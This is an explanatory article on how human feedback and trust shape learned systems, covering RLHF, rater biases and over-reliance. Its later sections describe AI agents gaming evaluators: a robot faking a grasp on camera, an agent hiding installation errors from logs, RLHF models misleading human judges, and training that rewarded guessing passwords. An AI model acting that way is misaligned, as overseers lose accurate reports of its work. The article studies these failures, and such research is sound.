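# Human-AI Interaction as a Safety Concern: How Feedback and Trust Shape Learned Systems

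## People as teachers and as users of learned systems

As a topic in AI safety, human-AI interaction is the study of how people and learned systems shape each other and the harm that can result. A learned system is software whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, much of the software that keeps cars in their lanes, and many programs that mark suspicious areas on medical scans. People affect such a system as teachers, when they supply the examples, ratings and corrections it learns from, and as users, when they decide, often many times a day, whether to follow, check or overrule it.

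### Training a policy from people's judgements

A learned system chooses its output or action in each situation by following a rule called a policy, which is usually a trained neural network. In a lane-keeping system, the policy uses what the cameras pick up to decide how to turn the wheel. In a chat assistant, it uses the conversation so far to produce a reply.

A chat assistant starts out as a language model that can only continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009. Given the same words, Tülu 3, a model with further training, produced his name and dates in office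 and then stopped.

Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good reply, but most people can pick the better of two replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these choices into a training signal. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the standard way to apply it to language models in 2022.

Developers first fine-tune the language model on written examples of questions with good answers, which gives them a starting policy that answers instead of rambling. They then sample several replies to the same prompt, which differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. A rater, whom the developer pays to judge outputs, reads two of the replies and picks the better one. Many such choices make up a dataset of pairs, each with a preferred reply and a rejected one.

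Next comes the reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of replies A and B. Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of being preferred. With a difference of 1, a rater prefers the higher-scored reply about 73% of the time, and with a difference of 3, about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, and a score means nothing as an absolute grade. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the formula also allows for inconsistent raters, since they sometimes prefer the lower-scored reply.

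Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to assign high probability to the choices raters made. If a rater prefers A and the model scored A one point above B, the model gave that choice a probability of 73%, and the penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.31. If the model instead scored A one point below B, the probability was 27%, the penalty is 1.31, and the correction to the network is larger. Comparisons are slow to collect, so developers have reason to choose the pairs carefully. In the original version of the method, according to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), researchers trained several reward models at once and asked people about the pairs on which those models disagreed most.

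At this point, training no longer requires human raters to read replies. The policy generates replies to a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

Left to run freely, this tends to go wrong. The reward model learned from the kind of text that the starting policy produced, and its scores for very different text are little better than guesses. Strong optimisation pressure, meaning training that pushes the policy hard towards high scores, will move it to wherever the guesses are too generous. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from where it began. For a prompt x and a reply y, training maximises the average of

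$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the probability that the current policy gives to the reply, π_start is the probability under the starting policy, and β sets the price. With β at 0.1, a reply that has become twenty times as likely as it was at the start costs 0.3 points, which it must earn back in score. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and so engineers speak of a KL penalty. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) gives its purpose as keeping the policy from over-optimising a reward model that is only a proxy. The penalty does not repair the proxy. It limits how far the policy can travel on the proxy's mistakes.

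RLHF works well enough to have become standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that on instruction-following tasks, people preferred InstructGPT models, which had this training, to much larger models without it. The textbook adds that companies usually keep updating the comparisons, reward models and safety policies rather than running the steps only once.

### What laboratories use besides raters

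By 2026, human ratings are one of several sources of feedback used in training. For some tasks, a computer can check the result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running tests on code. Lambert describes training on such tasks, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as the newest part of post-training and one that uses a growing share of computing power.

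Most questions people ask an assistant have no answer key. For these, developers can use another AI model to judge the responses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes a method in which an AI evaluator replaces or supplements human raters and bases its feedback on a "constitution", a set of principles that people wrote. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes such a document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) calls its own role in training "crucial", and *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. OpenAI also has written policies for its models, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that training the models to reason helps them follow these policies. An AI judge is cheap to run and does not tire,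 but it may pass its own biases on to the model being trained.

Developers still use human raters. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs for which the company engages paid workers, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the materials for that earlier model. Automatic checks also depend on people, who have to design them and notice when they are wrong. For example, the Anthropic card reports that some of the company's computer-use tasks opened on a login screen and supplied no password, and training rewarded the model for guessing common ones. Staff found this by reading training episodes. A wider audit then found that about half of the computer-use tasks either rewarded some kind of cheating or made it possible, and Anthropic withdrew them from later training until it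 could improve them.

### A driver and a doctor

Once a system is in use, its safety depends on a different set of people. One example is a driver on a motorway whose car steers itself and holds its speed. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the person does all the driving, though the car may have warnings or emergency braking. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed. A Level 2 system, also known as partial driving automation, handles both, as in this example, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to act. At Level 3 the system watches the road under set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the driver may look away but must take over when it signals. A Level 4 system needs nobody to take over within its limits, such as the streets of one city. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere without a person,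 and no manufacturer had achieved this by late 2025.

The doctor works in an emergency department and reads chest X-rays with the help of a program that outlines suspicious areas. The program is a form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient when they are making a decision. Older kinds follow hand-written rules, such as one that warns when two drugs interact badly, while newer ones have learned from past cases. With either kind, the doctor normally makes the decision and can ignore the advice.

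In research on such pairings, trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will serve one's goals in an uncertain situation. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on the system's output or leaving a task to it. Either can occur without the other. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people also rely on systems to save time or lighten their workload. The doctor may doubt the program and still accept its clean result because twenty patients are waiting. This is one reason measuring reliance takes more than asking people whether they trust a system.

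Over-reliance means following a system, or failing to check it, when it is wrong. The doctor over-relies if she treats a patient for a shadow that the program outlined by mistake, or if she misses a real one because the program didn't mark it. Researchers call this tendency to follow automated advice "automation bias". The driver who stops watching the road because the car has held its lane for months shows complacency. Under-reliance is the opposite error, such as when the doctor dismisses a correct outline after a week of false alarms.

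Professional training does not rule out such errors. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who filed a court brief with six cases that a language model had made up. They also had three language models label 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and counted a case as over-reliance only when all three agreed. Over-reliance cases grew in number between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and made up a sustained share of the incidents throughout. This is weak evidence of how often over-reliance occurs, because the database includes only incidents that someone noticed and thought worth submitting, and does not count the times people relied on AI and nothing went wrong.

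### How the two roles connect

Teaching a learned system and using it can form a feedback loop. People's judgements train the system, and its behaviour then raises or lowers users' trust in it. How much they rely on it determines which of its errors anyone catches and records. If the developer trains the next version on those records, users' trust in one version affects what the next one learns.

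If the X-ray program has been right for a month, the doctor may spend less time checking each film herself. If the program then misses a small collapsed lung, she may sign the film off as normal, and the hospital's file will record it that way. A developer who later used such files as training labels would train the next version to repeat the mistake, which would appear in the records as agreement between doctor and program. The driver's interventions could mislead in the same way. The car's log can show that something was wrong when he grabs the wheel, but if he is looking at his phone while the car drifts harmlessly over a line, the log may show only an uneventful trip.

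Developers can break the loop at this point by having specialists relabel the films or by comparing each film with a later and better scan. But for at least some systems, use can feed back into training. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company may train its models on people's interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding agent, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. When a user accepts a wrong answer because it matches his opinion, the conversation looks successful. Training on such conversations could encourage sycophancy, which is agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs.

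This is a safety question because the usual tests examine the system by itself. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, and the program finds 950 and misses 50. A doctor who reads every film with care catches 40 of those 50, so 10 patients go home untreated. The developer then releases a better version, which finds 970 and misses 30. Because it is so seldom wrong, the doctor now barely glances at unmarked films and catches only 6 of the 30. The program does better when tested alone, but 24 patients now go home untreated. If the doctor's habits had not changed, the new version would have cut the number to 6. Only studies of people and systems together can show which of these happens in practice. Ibrahim and colleagues argue on similar grounds that developers should measure over-reliance as a central part of their work, though their paper is an argument for such studies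 and not a trial.

Dung and Mai make the point more generally in their analysis of AI safety techniques. Ten independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in ten billion times, but if their failures coincide perfectly, they will all fail together one time in ten. Dung and Mai do not discuss drivers or doctors, but the same arithmetic applies. A Level 2 car with an attentive driver has two safeguards, and they stop being independent once the driver's attention depends on how well the car has been steering. The failures of the rater and the user may also be linked. Dung and Mai observe that RLHF assumes raters recognise good performance when they see it. When raters do not, training can favour errors that look right to a person reading quickly. The user who later receives such an error is probably reading quickly too, and may miss it for the same reason.

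## What a person's feedback tells a learning system

If a rater reads replies A and B carefully and picks A, her choice is good evidence that A is better. If she always picks the longer reply to finish early, her choice is evidence only about length. The reward model receives the same label in both cases, which records only that she picked A. The Bradley-Terry formula handles this by assuming that raters tend to pick the better reply but sometimes make mistakes. Every method of learning from people needs some assumption like this about how they produced their signals, and if it is wrong, the system can learn something that nobody meant to teach it.

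### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a single formula covers comparisons, ratings, demonstrations, corrections and several other signals. They treat whatever a person does as a choice c from a set C of things she could have done. The probability of each choice is proportional to the exponential of its value:

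$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(c')}}$$

Here r(c) is the value of the behaviour that the choice stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. (This β is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty.) At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large she picks the best option almost every time. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. A learner uses the formula to find values that make the observed choices likely. To do this, it needs the options the person had and the behaviour each one stood for.

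When a person compares two replies, her options are the two on the screen. When she gives a demonstration, her options are everything she could have done instead, and the learner assumes that what she did was close to the best of them. A demonstration is therefore richer evidence. Jeon et al. give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two routes that both reach the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns that the rug is bad but nothing about the goal. If she demonstrates the same route, the robot also learns that the goal matters, because she could have gone anywhere.

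A person can correct a learning system by, for example, pushing a robot's arm or tugging at a car's steering wheel. The learner treats the correction as a choice among all the pushes the person could have given. Each possible push stands for a new path, close to the old one but bent to pass through the point she pushed towards. The learner assumes she chose that point well.

Ratings are hard to interpret, though they look like the simplest kind of feedback. A system could take a score of +1 literally, as the value of what it did. But Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people praise and punish relative to what they expected. They therefore treat praise as a sign that the person prefers what the robot did to what they had expected it to do, and punishment as a sign of the reverse.

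A robot can learn the wrong preference if it is mistaken about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because she has no way to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that assumes she compared both will learn that she likes flashy packaging. In the paper's most extreme case, the robot mistakes her choice for the worst one available and moves towards the opposite of what she wants.

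### How people praise a learner

Standard reinforcement learning treats a reward as feedback on what the learner has just done. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, let people control the reward of a simulated robot and found that they also used it to steer what the robot would do next. Someone might reward the robot for facing a bowl, hoping it will pick the bowl up, but the algorithm credits whatever the robot did a moment earlier. When Thomaz and Breazeal changed the robot to accept guidance as well as rewards, a second group of users got significantly better results on several measures.

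Feedback also depends on how good the learner already is. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. For the first two runs, the dog behaved accordingly: a bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog took a safe detour, and a good dog took the shortest safe path. On the third run, every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, with punishments at one end and praise and treats at the other.

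The first step of that third run was identical for everyone. People who had watched a bad dog gave it a median rating of +24, those who had watched an alright dog gave it −23.5, and those who had watched a good dog gave it −18. If people were reporting the fixed value of a step, the three medians should have been about the same.

MacGlashan and his co-authors propose that people report something closer to the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the value of what the learner usually does. Suppose crossing the green is worth 0, the detour 5 and the shortest path 10. The detour then has an advantage of +5 for a dog that normally crosses the green and −5 for a dog that normally takes the shortest path. The fit is rough, because participants punished a dog that always takes the detour, even though the detour's advantage for that dog is about 0. But the advantage does explain why trainers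 stop praising a trick once the animal has learned it, since the trick is then no better than what the animal usually does.

Trainers can gradually praise a dog less without harming its training, but doing the same with a robot can undo what it learned. In a separate test, MacGlashan and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot with TAMER, an older algorithm that treats each piece of feedback as a sample of a fixed reward. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so it pulled the robot's estimate of the reward for staying below its estimate for moving. They designed this scenario to expose the fault, so it doesn't show how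 often trainers encounter it.

Their own algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an advantage, so praising an action always makes it more likely. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can still behave sub-optimally when people report rewards, advantages or just whether an action was right. They proved that a modified version converges in all three cases.

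Asking raters to compare two replies avoids some of this trouble. A rater who has come to expect more of an assistant may think less of both replies, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their scores.

### What people judge in a short clip

In robotics and driving, the rater usually compares two short clips of behaviour. Most methods assume that she prefers the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that she instead prefers the clip with less regret, meaning the one that departs less from the best possible course. When actions have predictable results,

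$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big(\text{reward in the clip} + V(\text{end})\big)$$

where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given situation.

The two rules give different answers for one of their examples, a car moving fast near a brick wall. Suppose a scrape loses 1 point and a crash loses 10 (these numbers are invented). In clip A, the car starts out safe and heads for the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash, when it can no longer be avoided. In clip B, the car starts where even the best driver would scrape the wall, scrapes it, and gets away.

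| | Reward in clip | V at start | V at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A (about to crash) | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Clip B (scrapes and escapes) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Clip A's summed reward is 1 point higher, so the formula predicts that 73% of people will choose it. If the formula uses regret instead, clip B is better by 10 points, and the prediction is that nearly everyone will choose B. Most people would surely pick B. A learner that assumes they chose by summed reward might then account for their preference for the clip with the scrape by concluding that scraping walls is good.

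To find out which rule people follow, Knox and colleagues taught participants to steer a delivery van around a grid, with rewards expressed in dollars, and then asked them to choose between pairs of clips. Removing people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep left 1,812 choices from 50 people. The regret model gave a typical choice a probability of about 57% (an average penalty of 0.57), compared with 54% (0.62) for the summed-reward model and 50% (0.69) for coin-flipping. Regret fits better, though neither rule fits closely. With small training sets, the regret model more often led to near-optimal driving, and with large ones both models led to it.

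The rule people follow also matters for a mathematical reason. If they choose by summed reward, raising every reward by the same amount changes no comparison between clips of equal length, so the shift cannot be detected from their choices. Yet it can completely change the best behaviour. A van that loses a point per step will hurry to its destination, while one that gains a point per step will drive around for ever. Knox and his co-authors proved that choices based on regret, given enough of them, do determine the best behaviour.

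The dispute matters less for chat assistants than for agents that work through long tasks, which are more like the van. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that most feedback for language models concerns single-step decisions, where the two rules are nearly the same.

### Confident wording

Even for a single reply, raters may reward something other than what the developer wants. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models answer the same kinds of request under hidden instructions about tone. One instruction asked for cautious, uncertain replies and another for authoritative and persuasive ones. Paid crowdworkers marked the errors in each reply, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a subset of 300 examples themselves. For factual errors, leaving out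 replies that refused to answer, the results were:

| Tone of replies | Crowdworkers saw errors in | Researchers saw errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed errors in all types of reply, but the bigger problem is that they found fewer than a third as many in the assertive replies as in the cautious ones, while the researchers found about twice as many. The cautious replies tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which probably explains their lower true error rate. Carelessness alone doesn't explain the crowdworkers' results, since they answered over 97% of attention checks correctly in the first part of the study. However, Hosking and colleagues knew what errors they were looking for, and they concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased.

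Raters tended to give more assertive replies higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of those replies may have been better, but a reward model trained on such scores is likely to reward a confident tone. It could also reward other things that please raters, such as agreement with their opinions. The problem is harder when raters lack the information to check a reply at all.

### Error, bias and disagreement

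Suppose reply A is better than reply B, and each rater has a 60% chance of picking A. The majority of 101 independent raters will then pick A about 98% of the time. The raters' mistakes are random error, so collecting more ratings makes the majority more reliable.

If B now has the more confident wording, so that each rater has a 60% chance of picking it, the majority of 101 raters will be wrong about 98% of the time. Because this bias is systematic, collecting more data makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

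Honest disagreement also produces the same split. Perhaps 60% of people want a short answer and 40% want a full one. Adding raters will measure that split more precisely, but it won't make the 40% wrong. A system trained on a single score may still give everybody the short answer.

All three situations can produce the same 60–40 record, so a developer cannot tell from the record alone which one she is in. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a formal version of this problem, in which a developer with different types of raters cannot work out the mix of types from pairwise choices and needs rankings of three or more replies.

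Asking the same person twice helps separate slips from settled tastes, because only the slips should change from one day to the next. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons with 10 people after three days. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time, but only 59% of the time when they had first rated it just slightly better. The sample is tiny, but the researchers left close calls out of their tests because of this low agreement.

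Feedback can be inconsistent because people lack a settled opinion, not just because they make slips. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research showing that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. In one public dataset, the same person saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated the exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100, so there was no preference to measure. In other cases, people seem to form an opinion on the spot. One rater scored a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version of the same request 0.

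Ghafouri and colleagues found that these inconsistencies lean in one direction, so they do not average out as random ones would. Among people rating harmful prompts, the more consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher than the other half, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this correlation may be an artefact, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent whatever they think. The researchers did not show that dropping the least consistent raters produces a better reward model, and they call this an open question.

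Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters remember their own choices. Fifty people compared pairs of AI replies and then explained their decisions. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the rejected reply as their choice. The raters missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details of the reply they had rejected. Missing a swap doesn't prove that the original choice was arbitrary, and nobody swaps replies in ordinary rating work. But the same people agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which is not far above chance.

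Wu then reversed some labels to test how labeling errors affect reward models. Reversing 10% at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The effect depended heavily on which labels were wrong. With 30% reversed, the smaller of two reward models changed its ranking of 23% of pairs when the reversed labels were on the clearest cases, and 40% when they were on the closest ones. Reversing every close call is a bias rather than random error, and people label close calls least consistently.

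Engineers often treat disagreement between raters as noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 39% of a widely used set of human comparisons as probable noise, while acknowledging that ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement. Removing those comparisons risks discarding sincere judgments. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined examples by hand and found that raters disagreed about length, format, taste, and whether and how the assistant should refuse. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), even specialists disagreed systematically when judging mental-health responses, because they worked from different professional frameworks.

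When raters disagree, combining their preferences into one score works like an election, and the Bradley-Terry model sets the voting rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) recounts the result that the model ranks replies as a Borda count would, by how often each one wins against the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of the votes against B and 60% against C, for a total of 120 points. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for a total of 140. B therefore gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to either alternative. B may well be the fairer choice, because no rater ranks it last. But by using the model, the developer has chosen how to settle disagreements between raters, probably without noticing.

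### Whether anyone can recover a preference

All these repairs assume that someone can tell a person's mistakes from her wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone is never enough to do this. They split a person into a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases. An observer sees only her behaviour, π = p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

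A commuter who drives home safely every day may want to get home and be good at driving. He may instead want to crash but be so bad at it that he always gets home safely, or he may want nothing and steer by fixed habit. All three accounts predict exactly the same driving, so watching him for longer can't show which one is true.

Choosing the simplest account doesn't single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes each pair of planner and reward. The account in which the commuter is trying to crash and failing differs from the sensible one by little more than a minus sign in front of the planner and another in front of the reward, so the two are about equally simple. The habit account is simpler still, because it needs little beyond a description of his driving, which every account has to produce anyway.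 These results depend on the programming language, and the argument that they hold for any reasonable one is only semi-formal.

Similar reasoning would imply that simplicity cannot separate the laws of physics from the starting state of the universe. Physicists seem to manage despite this because they mostly need predictions. All three accounts of the commuter also predict him perfectly, but the differences between them matter when a machine tries to help him get what he wants.

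The more practical reply is that weak assumptions may be enough. Nobody seriously believes that the commuter is trying to crash. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and call such premises "normative assumptions". They point out that people often agree about who is acting irrationally, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Researchers still disagree about how accurate the assumptions have to be.

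Hong and Bhatia (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that one can construct tiny biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under conditions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. A more accurate model of human choice lowers that limit, so it is worth having even if it is never perfect.

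A person's biases can even help a system learn her preferences, if the system knows about them. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a dangerous hole with rewards of different sizes on either side. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her path doesn't show which she prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, so a learner that knows about her optimism can infer her preference from her path.

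*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies the same idea to raters by letting β in the choice formula vary between comparisons, lowering it where a bias is likely. If a rater picks a reply that the reward model scored one point below its rival, that choice affects the reward model about a seventh as strongly at β = 0.2 as at β = 1. The method therefore needs a way to tell which comparisons to distrust, and the choices alone don't provide one. In the study of assertive replies, the researchers had to check the facts themselves to learn how badly tone had misled the crowdworkers.

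## When evaluators cannot see the mistakes

Evaluators, meaning anyone whose judgement goes into training, often can't check for mistakes, whereas the crowdworkers who missed errors in assertive replies could have looked up the facts. For example, if an assistant spends an hour changing files and then writes a summary, the person who rates the work may see only the summary. Training on her ratings could teach the assistant to write good summaries even when its work is bad.

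### Why training can favour appearance

The argument rests on three premises:

1. The reward depends on what the evaluator believes happened, since she can't mark down a failure she doesn't know about.
2. Her belief can change while the outcome stays the same. Deleting an error message makes the work look better and repairs nothing.
3. Changing her belief is sometimes easier than doing the task.

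Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, whatever the reason for the high score. When all three premises hold, training can therefore favour behaviour that only looks successful.

Some of the system's summaries will leave out a failure by chance. Those summaries earn better ratings, so training makes similar ones more common, even if the system doesn't intend to hide failures.

Evaluators judge by what they believe, and their beliefs can be wrong. It is an open question how often a system can get a high score more easily by misleading them than by doing the work. When anyone can check an answer at a glance, honest work is usually the easiest way to score well. Longer and harder tasks take more effort both to do and to check, but deleting a line from a log is as easy as ever. The problem should therefore grow as tasks get harder, unless evaluators get better at checking just as fast.

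Fooling a person is different from exploiting a flaw in the reward model. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained game-playing agents and simulated robots on comparisons between clips one or two seconds long. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. Anyone watching could see this fault, so new comparisons made during training can correct it, but they won't help if the people making them are also fooled.

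OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same research, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Evaluators were watching flat video, in which a hand in front of an object can look like a hand around it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. The post doesn't say how often such tricks appeared, so this example shows only that they can happen. The problem was also easy to fix, because once the researchers had noticed the trick, they could change what evaluators saw.

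### Hiding failures and overpaying to look good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned the argument into a theorem. Their imaginary evaluator knows what she values and chooses accordingly, apart from the usual random slips. Her only handicap is that she sees part of what happened and has to guess the rest. If s is what really happened and o(s) is the part she sees, then the value she expects is

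$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

where G is the true value of a course of events and B is the probability she gives to each one that might lie behind what she saw. Standard RLHF assumes that she sees everything. When she doesn't, it trains the policy to maximise the average of G_obs instead of G.

In the first example, an agent has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards, and the evaluator reads only the log. The agent can add a short instruction to its command to discard error messages. An empty log then means that the agent either skipped the installation or failed and hid the error.

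Suppose the installation works half the time (all the numbers in this example and the next are invented). Success is worth 6 points, a failure with a visible error −2, and skipping the job 0. A hidden failure is worth −5, because the user carries on as if nothing had gone wrong. If the evaluator thinks an empty log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure, it looks to her as though it is worth −0.5. The agent's three choices then compare as follows:

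| Agent's choice | Real average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 2 | 2 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.5 |

Training on the evaluator's judgements favours hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the evaluator rates the trained policy higher than the best policy and overestimates its results by more. If she thought an empty log had more than a 40% chance of hiding a failure, training would favour showing errors instead.

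More suspicion is not a general cure, as their second example shows. The agent has to install NumPy, a package for numerical computing. This time the log always shows errors, but a successful installation leaves no trace unless the agent asks for a long report, which the evaluator would rather not read. Suppose a quiet success is worth 6 points, a success with the long report 5, a failure −2 and skipping the job 0, and that the installation again works half the time. What the evaluator makes of a silent log now decides which choice looks best:

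| Agent's choice | Real average value | Value to her if she thinks silence means success 10% of the time | Value to her if she thinks so 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 2 | −0.7 | 1.7 |
| Install with a long report | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

The suspicious evaluator gets long reports she doesn't want, and the trusting one ends up without NumPy installed. With these numbers, the quiet installation never looks best to an evaluator, whatever she believes about silent logs, because skipping the job produces the same silent log with no risk of an error message.

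The agent gives up real value to produce the long report so that the evaluator won't underestimate the agent. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

They prove that these two failures cover every case in which the policy that looks best is not the best, provided that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower real value than the best policy, so the evaluator's net overestimate of it must be larger. She must therefore overestimate it more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification.

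Lang and colleagues also trained agents on the choices of a simulated evaluator. In the CUDA example, the agents switched between hiding and showing errors exactly where the theory predicted. In the NumPy example, the predictions failed in only four cases. When the researchers gave the learning algorithm the evaluator's exact beliefs, it found the best policy in three of four tests that standard RLHF had failed.

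Nobody knows a real person's beliefs perfectly, and even perfect knowledge of them may not reveal what that person values. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the evaluator's choices can't show how much she would mind an agent that hides them.

The theorem may overstate the danger because it assumes that the evaluator doesn't know how the agent behaves. If she knew its policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, her estimates would be right on average. Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic, but an evaluator who catches an agent hiding errors will presumably trust empty logs less. The theorem may understate the danger in another respect, because it leaves out agents that tell the evaluator what they have done, such as chat assistants, which write most of what their evaluators read.

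### An experiment with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a language model's mistakes harder for people to spot. In a reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. In a programming task, it had to write a program to solve a given problem.

The researchers then asked people to judge the models' outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Judges earned more for correct verdicts.

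During training, automatic substitutes for these judges supplied the reward. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on users' general preferences between chatbot replies. The programming task had no reward model. A pilot study had found that people mostly check code with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests in the official set.

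| Task and reward | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, judges approved outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the models were barely more accurate. In the worst case, the judges were less accurate than random guessing. They put in at least as much effort as before, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code.

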